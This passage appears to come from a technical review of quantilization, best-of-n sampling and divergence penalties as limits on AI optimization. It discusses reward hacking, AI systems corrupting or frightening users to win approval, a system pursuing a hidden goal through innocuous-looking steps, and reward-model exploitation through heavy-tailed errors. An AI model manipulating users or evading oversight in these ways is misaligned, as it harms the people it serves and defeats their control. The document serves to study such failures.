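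The result holds only in the easy setting described earlier, where the agent can reach any state and stay there, and good states are plentiful. Good states are plentiful if, for every threshold $\delta$, at most a share $\delta$ of the risky states have a true reward below $\delta$. At least half of the risky states, for example, must have a true reward of 1/2 or more. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that outside toy problems an agent usually cannot stay in a state it chooses, but they expect some weaker version of the assumption about plentiful reward to hold in many practical situations. When the agent cannot stay put, they can prove only a weaker bound.

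For value learning, the exploration phase is probably the bigger obstacle. The agent visits every state, including the corrupt ones, and in the model a state's corruption ends when the agent leaves it. A robot can read its sensor correctly again once it steps out of the shower, but a woman who has read a manipulative question may stay changed, which would make her later answers unreliable too. Everitt and colleagues list corruption that changes over time, or that the agent can influence, among their open questions.

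Randomness alone is not enough. In one example, one action leads to a good state and many others lead to a single corrupt state with a slightly higher observed reward. A maximizer that occasionally acts at random will spend nearly all its time in the corrupt state, because most random actions lead there. The quantilising agent chooses at random between the two states instead of among the actions, so it ends up in the good one half the time. A base distribution over questions has the same weakness as random actions if it contains hundreds of rewordings of one corrupting question, because each rewording adds to ε.

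### Experiments

Everitt and colleagues tested the agent in a small grid world. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but was truly worth 0, one to four goal tiles were worth 0.9, and empty tiles were worth 0.1. Q-learning, a standard maximizing method, got stuck on the corrupt tile and averaged a true reward of 0.01 to 0.03. The quantilising agent with the theorem's recommended threshold of 0.8 averaged 0.05 with one goal tile, 0.50 with two and 0.77 with four. A threshold of 0.2 raised the average with one goal tile to 0.38. None of these grids has as many good states as the theorem assumes, which may be why the recommended threshold did badly with one goal tile. Results also varied greatly between runs.

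Carey used three video-game tasks in which maximizing the explicit reward leads to a degenerate strategy. In one, a simulated robot was supposed to hop forward, but the explicit reward was how far it leaned, so a maximizer learned to lean over and fall. In another, a maximizer could score at pinball by trapping the ball between two bumpers forever. The third rewarded a car for its distance to the right instead of for reaching the finish line. Carey's quantilizers ranked recordings of human play by explicit reward and learned to imitate only the highest-ranked ones.

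The quantilizers beat the maximizers on true performance in all three games. Only the quantilizer that copied the top 1% in the hopping task clearly beat plain imitation of all the recordings. In the other two games, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball, so success did not follow the theory closely. Carey notes that his systems had only samples of the base distribution and learned only an approximation of the quantilizer. The experiments support quantilization as protection against a bad reward, but they give less reason to prefer it to imitation. None of the experiments involved a user whose feedback the system could corrupt.

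### Where a trusted base distribution comes from

The guarantee is relative to the base distribution, so most of the difficulty lies in finding a good one. Taylor suggests weighting actions by how likely a human is to take them. For an assistant choosing which question to ask, the base distribution could be the questions a careful interviewer would ask.

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers building such a distribution from a language model trained on human text. The designer would prompt the model to write as a good person trying to do the task, then quantilize over its outputs. Even a single sample can go wrong, because the model may imitate someone who only thinks he is good. Asking for an extremely capable good person makes the outputs more useful but serious accidents more likely. Drawing many samples and keeping the best selects for increasingly atypical authors, one of which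 might be a deceptive AI imitating a human expert.

The post concludes that quantilizing adds little to the underlying model, since whatever makes the output more powerful also makes it more dangerous. Selecting the top hundredth adds less than 7 bits of optimization and takes about 100 samples for each output, and every further bit doubles that number. Taylor proposed a variant, targeted-impact quantilization, which would require low impact only in a chosen domain and so might allow more benefit elsewhere. The post questions whether this variant escapes the trade-off between power and safety, because it appears to use the same selection rule.

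A reply to the post argues that this comparison misses the purpose of quantilizers, which should be safer than systems that search freely for high scores when the base distribution is safe and the task needs only light filtering. The reply adds that an unsafe training distribution is a more important danger than the filtering. Both points are consistent with the arithmetic for choosing a question, where the risk in getting a useful answer depends on the ratio of ε to $u$. The choice of base distribution fixes that ratio, and changing $q$ can't improve it in the worst case.

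### Setting q when the corruption rate is unknown

The designers need an estimate of $\varepsilon$ to compute $\varepsilon/q$, and estimating the rate of a rare event takes many samples. If someone inspects $n$ independent questions and finds no corrupting one, she can be 95% confident that $\varepsilon$ is below about $3/n$. To show that $\varepsilon$ is below one in a million, she would have to inspect about three million questions. She would also have to recognize corrupting questions, and reading one might impair her ability to do so.

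Sharma and colleagues found severe potential to distort beliefs at a rate of about 1 in 1,300 in existing systems. If ε equalled that rate, selecting from the top 1% would allow a risk of nearly 8% per choice. To keep the risk below 1%, a designer would have to select from at least the top 8%.

Choosing $q$ by its effect on results is also difficult. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes findings that this effect depends on the tails of two distributions, the true value of the options and the error in their proxy scores. If extreme values are more common than extreme errors, a very high score usually indicates a very good option, and selecting harder remains useful. If extreme errors are more common, the top scores come mostly from errors, and further selection is useless and can eventually lower the true value. A designer would have to know how common extreme errors are, but ordinary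 testing rarely reaches them.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives some reason to think a suitable middle setting exists. It proves, within its model, that a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a proxy reward causes catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. But an agent that stays close enough to policies that are sensible without that information can outperform them. The model uses a soft penalty for straying from those policies instead of a quantile. A designer would still need to find the right strength for the penalty.

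### A base that already contains disasters

If $\varepsilon$ is at least $q$, the bound $\varepsilon/q$ is at least 1 and guarantees nothing. This can happen with a base distribution of ordinary human behaviour. Salespeople routinely frighten customers into buying insurance, so a base distribution that imitates sales conversations may corrupt the woman far more often than once in 1,000 questions. The quantilizer will favour the most effective of these questions, since they earn the most approval.

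Ordinary actions can also have very large effects, good or bad. Suppose half the options in the base distribution have a hidden benefit of 1,000 and the other half a hidden harm of 1,000, neither of which appears in the proxy score. If options are chosen at random, the benefits and harms cancel out on average. But if a quantilizer's top fraction happens to contain only harmful options, every choice it makes causes a harm of 1,000. MIRI reports that Taylor identified this weakness herself.

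Carey shows that if hidden benefits and hidden losses may both be unlimited, only pure imitation has any guarantee, and that if hidden losses have a limit but benefits don't, either imitation or maximization has a better guarantee than a quantilizer. The bound on the probability of corruption still holds in all these cases, because a probability can't be negative and so there are no hidden benefits to lose. But keeping the woman's judgment intact doesn't ensure that a choice is good for her in other ways.

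### Learning the base distribution and the score

*Recursive Quantilizers II*, by Abram Demski, attempts to have the system learn the parts that designers can't specify. The options are now whole question-answering systems rather than questions. Each can answer ordinary questions and propose both a safe distribution over question-answering systems and a way of scoring them.

People supply the first distribution and the first scoring rule, and a quantilizer uses them to produce a new distribution of systems. The process then draws two systems independently from this distribution, takes a scoring rule from one and a safe distribution from the other, and quantilizes again. It repeats this until another round changes nothing. No system judges itself, so an independent one may spot its mistakes. The first round takes human feedback literally, while later rounds can interpret it more carefully,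 for example by recognizing which ratings are corrupt. Demski hopes the systems could learn this way to avoid manipulation in general, including in how they judge one another.

Demski raises two serious objections to his own design. One is that each round multiplies the bound on the risk of catastrophe by up to $1/q$. With a starting risk of 1 in a million and $q = 1/100$, the bound after one round is 1 in 10,000. If the next round starts from a distribution with that risk, its bound is 1 in 100, and after a third round the bound is 1, so it no longer limits the risk. Later rounds might get better at detecting catastrophes and so reduce the risk faster than selection increases it, but Demski has no argument that they would improve enough.

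His other objection is that a good question-answering system may be harder to find than a bad one. A system preserves the intended values only if it fits the human feedback closely, and many other value systems are just as coherent. The chance of drawing a system with the wrong values may therefore exceed the $q$ needed to find a good one. This would reverse Kosoy's condition for questions, which requires useful options to be far more common than corrupting ones.

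The discussion under the post contains two possible repairs. The first is to start from a system that already works fairly well and consider only small modifications, so that catastrophic changes would have to be rare only among its close neighbours. But a neighbour might give nearly identical answers while preferring that its successors have different values, so the designers would need a very careful definition of closeness. The second is to stop if a round fails to substantially reduce the estimated risk of catastrophe. If every round halved the actual risk, the total risk over any number of rounds would stay below twice that of the first round. But the systems themselves would produce the estimates, and one bad estimate could let a catastrophic system through. Demski suspects that quantilizers may be the wrong starting point for this purpose.

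## Quantilization over many steps

An assistant that learns a person's values asks many questions, so designers need to know the risk over a whole interview. If each question can do harm only on its own, the total risk is the sum of the risks from each question. If the harm comes from a particular sequence of questions, the bound on the risk grows by a factor of $1/q$ with every step and soon becomes too large to be useful.

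### When risks add and when they multiply

In the earlier example with $q = 1/100$ and one corrupting question in a million, each question had a risk of at most 1 in 10,000. Over 1,000 questions, the total risk is at most 1,000 × 0.0001, or 10%. For $n$ questions,

$$\text{total risk} \le \frac{n\,\varepsilon}{q}.$$

To keep the total risk below $R$ while nearly every question is useful, the designers need $\varepsilon \le R\,u/n$, where $u$ is again the share of useful questions. If they accept a total risk of 1% over 1,000 questions and 1 in 100 questions is useful, ε can be at most 1 in 10 million.

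The total risk may be much lower than the sum if the risks are correlated. *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform* discusses a design in which an AI simulates its users' work over 1,000 cycles, each with a 0.1% risk of a successful attack by a hostile AI. If the cycles are independent, the chance of at least one successful attack is about 63%. (Kosoy gives 37%, which is the chance that none succeeds.) But if the AI already knows whether an attack would succeed, the outcome is the same in every cycle and the total risk is still 0.1%. Similarly, if a question about fire can corrupt the woman only if she has a phobia, asking it 1,000 times is hardly riskier than asking it once.

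The sum is valid only if, whatever has happened so far in the interview, the next question drawn from the base distribution has a probability of at most ε of corrupting a user who is not yet corrupted. A series of individually harmless questions could violate this condition by leaving her tired or frightened, and so easier to corrupt.

Harm that depends on the whole sequence has a much weaker bound. The single-choice limit of $1/q$ applies at every step, and the probability of a particular sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so

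$$Q(a_1,\dots,a_n) \le \frac{\gamma(a_1,\dots,a_n)}{q^n}.$$

With $q = 0.1$, ten steps can make a sequence of actions 10 billion times more likely. Suppose a careful interviewer asks about fire one time in ten, and that ten such questions in a row would frighten the woman into agreeing to anything. The interviewer has a 1 in 10 billion chance of asking ten in a row. But if questions about fire are the highest-scoring tenth at every step, the quantilizer is certain to do so.

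Designers could select less strongly at each step, but over many steps this leaves almost no selection at each one. To keep the total factor at 100 over ten steps, they would have to set $q$ to about 0.63. Over 1,000 steps, they would need a $q$ of about 0.995, which discards only the worst 0.5% of questions each time.

### Quantilizing whole policies

The system can instead draw complete policies from the base distribution, each of which specifies how to continue after any answer the woman gives. It ranks them by their predicted score for the whole interview and picks one at random from the top fraction $q$. Each policy is then at most $1/q$ times as likely as it was under the base distribution, however long the interview is. With $q = 0.1$, the run of ten questions about fire has a probability of at most 1 in a billion.

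This protection makes the interview much less useful. With the earlier figures, where 1 in 100 questions is useful and $q = 1/100$, a system that quantilizes each of 1,000 questions asks nearly 1,000 useful ones. An interview drawn from the base distribution contains about 10 useful questions, and the best hundredth of complete interviews contain about 19 on average. The bound on the total risk from questions that do harm by themselves is 10% whether the system quantilizes single questions or whole policies, so in this example selecting whole policies gives up nearly all the benefit to protect against harmful sequences.

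### Quantilal policies

Designers can do better if they know more about how harm arises. Taylor considered a series of independent choices whose harms add up. Kosoy extended this to Markov decision processes, in which each action can change the next state, and called the resulting policies quantilal.

In her version, the system knows the reward $R(s)$ of each state but not a penalty $P(s)$, which is never negative. It assumes only that the base policy $\sigma$ has an average penalty of at most 1. A constant $\eta$ converts penalties into units of reward, so hidden harm costs the base policy at most $\eta$ on average. The system chooses the policy $\pi$ with the best result under the worst possible penalty:

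$$\max_\pi \; \inf_P \; \mathbb{E}_\pi[R-\eta P] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\sigma[P]\le 1.$$

The averages run over time, usually with a discount factor $\lambda$ that gives later steps less weight. Let $Z_\pi(s)$ be the discounted share of time that policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$. The worst penalty falls entirely on the state that $\pi$ visits most often relative to the base policy. A penalty of $1/Z_\sigma(s)$ on that state costs the base policy exactly 1 on average and costs $\pi$ the ratio of the two shares. The objective therefore becomes

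$$\max_\pi\left[\sum_s Z_\pi(s)R(s)-\eta\max_s\frac{Z_\pi(s)}{Z_\sigma(s)}\right].$$

The ratio plays the role of $1/q$. It does not multiply with every step because it compares the total time spent in each state rather than the probability of a particular sequence.

Suppose the woman can be in three states. In the first she answers dull questions, with a proxy reward of 0. In the second she answers useful ones, with a reward of 0.9. In the third she is frightened and approves of everything, with a reward of 1. The base policy spends 99%, 0.9% and 0.1% of its time in these states. Let $\eta$ be 0.005, and suppose for simplicity that the assistant can divide its time freely among the three states.

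| Policy | Useful | Frightened | Proxy reward | Largest ratio | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0.9% | 0.1% | 0.0091 | 1 | 0.0041 |
| Quantilal policy | 90% | 10% | 0.91 | 100 | 0.41 |
| Maximizer | 0% | 100% | 1 | 1,000 | −4 |

The quantilal policy has the best guarantee here, although the woman is frightened a tenth of the time. If the average hidden harm under the base policy could exceed 0.0091, imitation would have the best guarantee by the same calculation.

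Repetition still matters if corruption is permanent. Suppose each question from the base policy has a 1 in a million chance of corrupting the woman for good, and $\lambda = 0.999$, so the system looks about 1,000 steps ahead. She then spends about 0.1% of the discounted time corrupted under the base policy, and a policy with a ratio of 100 could raise this to 10%. The state must also record everything relevant to the harm. If it leaves out how many questions about fire she has just read, the penalty can't depend on whether the next one is her first or her tenth.

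Kosoy proved that a quantilal policy needs to depend only on the current state and the time, or only on the state if the discount factor is constant. The same is true of ordinary optimal policies, but an optimal policy can always be deterministic, while a quantilal policy generally has to randomize. The quantilal policy's guaranteed value changes continuously with the parameters. If the base policy depends only on the current state, this value also converges as the system gives more and more weight to the distant future.

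An algorithm can also find a quantilal policy in polynomial time, meaning that the computation grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. An earlier proof covered approximations of any desired accuracy, and Kosoy (2018), in *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, gave an exact method. It solves a linear program, a standard optimization problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. The unknowns are the guaranteed value $V$ and, for every state $s$ and action $a$, the discounted share of time $x(s,a)$ that the policy spends taking that action in that state. The program maximizes $V$ under these constraints:

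- The shares are non-negative and add up to 1.
- They obey the environment's dynamics. If $\zeta_0(t)$ is the probability of starting in state $t$ and $p(t\mid s,a)$ is the probability of moving there, then $\sum_a x(t,a)-\lambda\sum_{s,a}p(t\mid s,a)\,x(s,a)=(1-\lambda)\zeta_0(t)$.
- The policy spends no time in states that the base policy never visits.
- For every state $s$ that the base policy does visit, $V$ is at most the average reward minus $\eta\sum_a x(s,a)/Z_\sigma(s)$.

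The probability of taking an action in a state is that action's share of the time spent there. A problem with 100 states and 10 actions has 1,001 unknowns, which a computer can easily solve for, but a conversation has vastly more possible states. The method also requires the probabilities of moving between states, which an assistant that is still learning how the woman reacts does not know.

The designers must also decide how hard to select. For tasks that a system can attempt repeatedly, Kosoy proposes gradually tuning the quantilization fraction until the system reaches a set level of performance. As with single questions, this is safe only if the intended solution takes less optimization than any harmful one. The designers could test this assumption by adding a harmless decoy goal that earns the maximum reward, such as sending a particular message over an internet connection the system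 is not supposed to have. The decoy should be harder than the intended task but easier than a real attack. If the system reaches the decoy first, the designers learn that their security has failed.

### Delegation

In delegative reinforcement learning, the system learns from its user which actions are safe. The system and the user share one set of controls, such as a keyboard. At each step, the system either acts or hands control to the user and observes what she does. It takes only actions that it is fairly confident she could take in the same situation, and it delegates less often as it learns.

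Kosoy designed this method to avoid traps, which are mistakes that permanently rule out good performance. An ordinary learner discovers the best actions by trying everything, including the traps, so most earlier guarantees assume that there are no traps or that the learner can start again after a mistake. In the renovation, a trap might be an order to demolish a wall that holds up the roof. The assistant doesn't need to find out what this order does if it never sees the woman do anything like it.

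The guarantee assumes that she never enters a trap while she is in control and that she sometimes takes an optimal action. She doesn't have to choose well most of the time, because the assistant can learn from the results which of her actions work best. An earlier variant, delegative inverse reinforcement learning, required the best action to be the one she was most likely to take.

The assumption that she never enters a trap is strong. Suppose she repairs a socket with the power on, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing her, and is unharmed. An assistant that assumes she never takes fatal risks may conclude that such repairs are safe. If it arranges 1,000 of them, the chance of a death is about 63%. Kosoy planned to replace this assumption by combining delegation with quantilal policies, so that the user could have a small risk of entering a trap. The performance guarantee would then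 be weaker, with an additional loss proportional to that risk.

### The Hippocratic principle

Kosoy later proposed a safety standard called the Hippocratic principle. It requires that, by the user's own beliefs, the expected outcome of using the AI is no worse than that of handling things herself. A user who has such an AI therefore has no reason, in her own view, to leave it switched off while she looks for a better design.

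Formally, the system considers many possible worlds $\upsilon$, weighted by its prior $\zeta$. In each world, $V_\upsilon(T)$ is the value of the outcome to her at a stopping point $T$. The principle requires, for every such stopping point,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\upsilon\sim\zeta}\left[\big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{user}}[V_\upsilon(T)]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{AI}}[V_\upsilon(T)]\big)_+\right]\le\beta,$$

where $\beta$ is a small tolerance and the plus sign means that negative differences count as zero. Gains in some worlds therefore can't make up for losses in others. Suppose a plan raises her chance of success by 10 percentage points in nine worlds out of ten and lowers it by 10 points in the other. It gains 8 points on average, but its average shortfall is 1 point, so it violates the principle if $\beta$ is smaller than that.

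A system can satisfy the principle trivially by always delegating. To be useful, it needs reliable information about the user's policy and preferences to tell when an intervention will help. Kosoy argues that this information would also make the system unlikely to resist modification, because a plan to resist would have to be close to something the user might do herself and end with her reporting that things had gone well.

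### Timeline-driven learning

Hippocratic timeline-driven learning is Kosoy's example of a method that meets this standard and can still outperform the user. The task is one that either succeeds or fails, and any corruption of the user counts as failure. At every moment, she reports her timeline, which gives the probability that she will have succeeded or failed by each future date if she continues alone. The system learns to predict both her actions and her reports. It then repeats a short cycle:

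1. It reads from her timeline how likely she is to fail within a short period, such as the next hour. Since corruption counts as failure, this is an upper bound on ε, the probability that an hour of her own actions corrupts her.
2. It quantilizes over what she might do in that hour. The score is the chance of eventual success that it expects her to report at the end.
3. It chooses $q$ so that the expected benefit outweighs the added risk. If no such $q$ exists, it leaves her in control.
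4. After the hour, she gives a new timeline and the cycle starts again.

Kosoy describes this as gradually bending the user's trajectory towards success. The risk of corruption from each manoeuvre is at most $\varepsilon/q$. In some stored copies of the discussion, the fraction bar is missing and the bound appears as a product, which would wrongly imply that harder selection is safer.

A reply to the proposal gives the example of a user who might eat a cannabis brownie, which would make her much more optimistic about the task and much less likely to succeed. A system that maximized her later optimism would make sure she ate it. Suppose instead that the system draws five samples of what she might do in the next hour and picks the one it predicts will leave her most optimistic. She reports a 99% chance of not failing within that hour. If her report is accurate, each sample has at most a 1%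 chance of including the brownie or any other failure. The chance that at least one of the five includes a failure is therefore at most 5%, which limits the risk even if the system always prefers the brownie. When no sample includes a failure, the system picks the best of five sound options.

The reply originally applied the 99% to eventual success. Its author later marked that version as not quite right, and the corrected version applies the figure to the next hour. Kosoy had explained that the difference matters because people usually want help with hard tasks, on which they expect to fail eventually. If the woman gives herself a 30% chance of success, her report allows a 70% chance of failure, and most of the paths that end with her reporting success might be corrupt. But she may be confident that she won't fail within the hour. If her prognosis has improved by then, the improvement is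 probably genuine.

If her chance of success is 30%, a manoeuvre that ends in failure 5% of the time is still worthwhile as long as it raises her chance above about 31.6% the rest of the time, because 0.95 × 31.6% is about 30%.

A 5% risk is far too high to repeat many times, so the method needs a very low risk of near-term failure. Suppose the woman's risk is 1 in 100,000 per hour. Over 1,000 hours, her risk would be up to 1% on her own and up to 5% with the best-of-five method. The risks add instead of multiplying because each new timeline gives a new bound on ε for her current situation. If an earlier manoeuvre had left her close to failure, an accurate report would show this, and the system could select less or return control to her.

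### Good moves that look bad

Another reply is that the method can reach superhuman results only through situations that people recognize as good. Chess programs beat people partly with moves that many people would consider bad. People can also approve of a good move for the wrong reason and be pleasantly surprised later. If the program is much better than they are, people may misjudge a large share of the moves that both rate highly.

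The reply extends this to a system that has a strong preference for an outcome its users would find frightening, such as turning off the stars. The system could steer towards that outcome while choosing ordinary-looking actions at every step. Quantilization would exclude actions that people almost never take, but it would not exclude a series of acceptable actions that serves the system's goal. According to the reply, repeated quantilization also has much worse bounds than quantilization over the whole game.

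Kosoy answers that timeline-driven learning scores each manoeuvre by the user's evaluation at the end of it, not by a distant goal of the system's own. In chess, the system would look for a short sequence of moves that leads to a position the user considers good but would need luck to reach alone. Repeating this should produce play well above the user's level, though below that of an unrestricted program. Kosoy concedes that such a system might not be able to compete with an unrestricted AI. The critic accepted that he had misunderstood the method but noted that it relies heavily on the user's estimates.

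Kosoy responds to the problem of misjudged moves by arguing that an AI can give people information they would otherwise lack. Someone who knows that a move came from an exhaustive search of the game can trust it without understanding it. The critic considers this a better model of human judgment, but still would not want an AI to use it to infer his values. In the renovation example, the woman might reasonably trust a calculation that a beam will hold, but no comparable calculation can settle how much she should care about keeping the old staircase.

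### How much depends on the user's calibration

A numerical example illustrates the critic's remaining concern. Suppose the woman gives the renovation a 30% chance of success, and that after an hour of work on her own her reports would follow a bell curve around 30% with a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest report from five such hours averages about 35.8%. A person is calibrated if events she gives a 36% chance happen 36% of the time. If the woman is calibrated, the gain is real, because the system selected only on her reports. Allowing for a 5% risk of failure, her chance of success is about 34%.

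If she overreacts to good news, so that only a quarter of each change in her reports is real, the true chance rises to only about 31.5%. The same subtraction leaves 29.9%, slightly worse than if she had worked alone. Ordinary overconfidence can therefore lead to a violation of the Hippocratic principle even without corruption.

She also has to be calibrated in situations that she would rarely reach without help. After 20 manoeuvres, each chosen as the best of five, a particular course of events can be up to $5^{20}$, or about 95 trillion, times as likely as if she had worked alone. The bound on the total risk is still a sum, but only if her reports of near-term risk remain accurate in these unfamiliar situations, and her past record is little evidence of whether they will.

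Her estimate of near-term failure is probably the hardest one to check. By the rule used earlier for rare corrupting questions, showing with 95% confidence that her hourly risk is below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 independent hours without a failure. Someone would also have to recognize the failures, and a corrupted user may not notice her own corruption. And if her judgment shifts slightly every hour, she may not assign a failure to any single hour, so her timeline would give no warning.

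## Limits on optimization in language models

When a language model serves as the base distribution, researchers call it the reference model. The proxy score usually comes from a reward model trained on human ratings. Developers commonly limit optimization of this score in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the reference model writes $n$ answers and the system uses the one with the highest score. In training with a divergence penalty, a copy of the reference model learns to write high-scoring answers but loses reward for departing from the original. Best-of-$n$ sampling, like quantilization, limits how much more likely any single answer can become. The penalty limits only the average departure from the reference model, which leaves far more room for rare corrupting answers.

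### Best-of-n as approximate quantilization

An answer can win only if it appears among the $n$ drafts. If the reference model writes answer $a$ with probability $\gamma(a)$, the chance that $a$ appears at least once is at most $n\gamma(a)$, so

$$Q_n(a) \le n\,\gamma(a).$$

If a share ε of the reference model's answers is corrupting, best-of-n sampling picks a corrupting answer with probability at most $n\varepsilon$, however highly those answers score. This is the quantilizer's bound with $q = 1/n$.

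Best-of-n sampling only approximates a quantilizer. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) describe best-of-n by the percentile $u$ of the winning answer's score, which has density $nu^{n-1}$. This density reaches $n$ only at $u = 1$, while a quantilizer that samples from the top $1/n$ of answers has density $n$ throughout that range and zero below it. With $n = 100$, best-of-n picks from the top hundredth only about 63% of the time.

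In the renovation example, 1 in 100 questions is useful and 1 in a million is corrupting. Under the worst ranking, best-of-100 sampling selects a useful question 63% of the time, with a corruption risk of about 1 in 10,000. A quantilizer with the same risk almost always selects a useful one. Best-of-500 selects a useful question 99% of the time, but its corruption risk is about 1 in 2,000.

Best-of-n has a practical advantage over the exploring agent that Everitt and colleagues studied, which had to visit every corrupt state. The reward model scores all the drafts, but the woman reads only the winning question, so a corrupting draft that loses can't affect her.

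### Training with a divergence penalty

Best-of-100 requires 100 drafts for every answer. Training avoids this expense by changing the model itself. The usual objective is

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[R] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the reference model, $R$ is the score and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence averages, over the trained model's own answers, the logarithm of how much more likely it has made them. Its unit is the nat. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the solution, which multiplies each answer's original probability by an exponential of its score:

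$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_0(a)\, e^{R(a)/\beta}.$$

Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and $\beta = 0.1$. If nearly all answers score close to 0, an answer that scores 1 can become about 22,000 ($e^{10}$) times as likely. Halving $\beta$ squares that factor.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a small example with three possible answers. The reference model writes the first two 49% of the time each and the third 2% of the time. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but a flawed reward model scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The score is a fairly good guide on typical answers, but the rare third answer is the worst and scores highest. Applying the formula with weaker and weaker penalties gives these results:

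| Penalty strength $\beta$ | Share of the third answer | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 2% | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 4% | 0.82 |
| 0.01 | 23% | 0.78 |
| 0.005 | 69% | 0.55 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 0.40 |

Developers often adjust $\beta$ to hold the divergence near a target, but a divergence budget does not cap the probability of a single answer. If training raises the probability of corruption from ε to $p$ and changes nothing else, the divergence is

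$$p\log\frac{p}{\varepsilon} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

A quantilizer with $q = 1/100$ has a divergence of $\log 100$, or about 4.6 nats, and if one question in a million is corrupting, its risk of asking one is at most 1 in 10,000. A trained model with the same divergence could corrupt the woman 38% of the time. If corrupting questions were a million times rarer still, it could do so 18% of the time, so the rarity that makes quantilization safe helps very little here.

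### Heavy-tailed errors

The problem is worst when the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the score as true utility plus an error. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of $x$. If the reference model's scores are heavy-tailed, some policies reach an arbitrarily high average score with arbitrarily small divergence from the reference model. If the errors are heavy-tailed and utility is light-tailed, the average utility of these policies is hardly better than the reference model's.

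A policy can behave almost exactly like the reference model but, on rare occasions, give an answer with an extremely high score. Suppose the reference model's chance of scoring above $x$ is $1/x^3$. Moving 1% of the probability to answers that score above 1,000 raises the average score by at least 10 and produces a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from the reference model. Moving 0.001% to answers that score above 1,000,000 also raises the average by at least 10, but the divergence is only 0.0003 nats. If the chance of scoring above $x$ were $e^{-x}$, either move would produce a divergence of about 10 nats.

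Kwa and colleagues also prove that if utility has no upper limit, and utility and error are independent and light-tailed, weakening the penalty raises utility without limit. Their negative result shows only that the bad policies exist. They think ordinary training with a fixed penalty is more likely to increase both the score and the divergence, which could still produce high utility. They consider a bad outcome more likely when developers cap the divergence or adjust the penalty to reach a target.

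Researchers looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, using random text and, for the larger model, text from a chatbot. The scores appeared mostly light-tailed. They also searched for text that the larger model would overrate. Producing the best text from this search in 1% of responses would require more than 13 nats and raise the average score by less than 0.03. This suggests that heavy-tailed errors aren't the main problem in those models, though a stronger search might have found worse cases.

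A bounded score, such as an approval rating from 0 to 100, cannot have heavy tails, but it can still favour rare answers by a factor of $e^{R/\beta}$, as in the three-answer example. Designers could replace each score with its percentile among the reference model's answers. Under the formula for the best policy, no answer then becomes more than about $1/\beta$ times as likely as it was under the reference model, so $\beta = 0.01$ gives a cap of about 100. Khalaf and colleagues show that best-of-n with a randomly varying $n$ closely matches this policy. The cap depends on training finding that policy and on the highest percentiles being accurate.

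### Imitators in new situations

Both methods assume that the reference model resembles people the designers trust. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that a system can stay close to an imitator without staying close to the person it imitates. Training heavily penalizes an imitator for giving almost no probability to something people do, but hardly penalizes it for giving a little probability to things they never do. Suppose a careful interviewer never uses frightening pictures, but a model of her gives them a probability of 1 in 1,000. A system that copies the model exactly has zero divergence from the model and infinite divergence from the interviewer.

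The main theorem concerns situations that have never occurred before. Suppose none of the interviews in the training data mentions a heat pump. The data are then consistent with an interviewer who is careful until someone mentions a heat pump, and then says whatever earns the most approval. An ideal Bayesian imitator (one that weighs every hypothesis consistent with the data) gives this hypothesis some weight, and more weight the simpler it is to describe. If the exception takes 20 extra bits to describe, the hypothesis gets about a millionth of the weight of the one without it. An optimized system can therefore adopt the exception and diverge from the imitator by about 14 nats in total, however long it goes on seeking approval. More training data helps extremely slowly, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

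Cohen and colleagues trained a teacher to converse with a simulated student and rewarded it for the positive sentiment of the student's replies. Mixtral, an open language model, played the student and also served as the reference model. The teacher was allowed a KL divergence from the reference model of 10 or 20 nats over the whole conversation, and it learned to say nothing. The student also sent empty replies, and the sentiment model gave each one a neutral score of 0.5. With 20 nats, most of the teacher's divergence came in the first few turns, and staying silent after that added almost no divergence. An AI judge preferred the reference model's teaching to that of the 20-nat teacher in 89% of comparisons, and to that of the 10-nat teacher in 85%.

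A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence, so the 10-nat teacher was probably further from human behaviour than from the model of that behaviour. Longer conversations did not weaken the effect. The researchers conclude that developers should watch the total divergence of a conversation instead of the divergence per word.

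The theorem assumes an idealized imitator that nobody could build, and silence is a mild failure. Still, the experiment confirms that a system can switch an imitator into a simple behaviour that people rarely show while using little of its budget. A cap also depends on the imitator, but it limits this switch better than a budget does. If the switch has a 1 in a million chance under the reference model, picking the best of 100 whole conversations raises that chance to at most 1 in 10,000. Picking the best of 100 at every reply doesn't give this protection, because each reply can raise the chance by a factor of up to 100 and these factors multiply.

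Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator. It gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible hypothesis assigns to it, and uses the leftover probability to ask a person for help. A system that stays close to this imitator is then guaranteed, with high probability, to stay close to the person. This resembles the delegation methods described earlier. Nobody yet has a practical way to train a language model like this.

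### Penalizing the average ratio

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, recommend a different penalty, the chi-squared divergence:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}\right] - 1.$$

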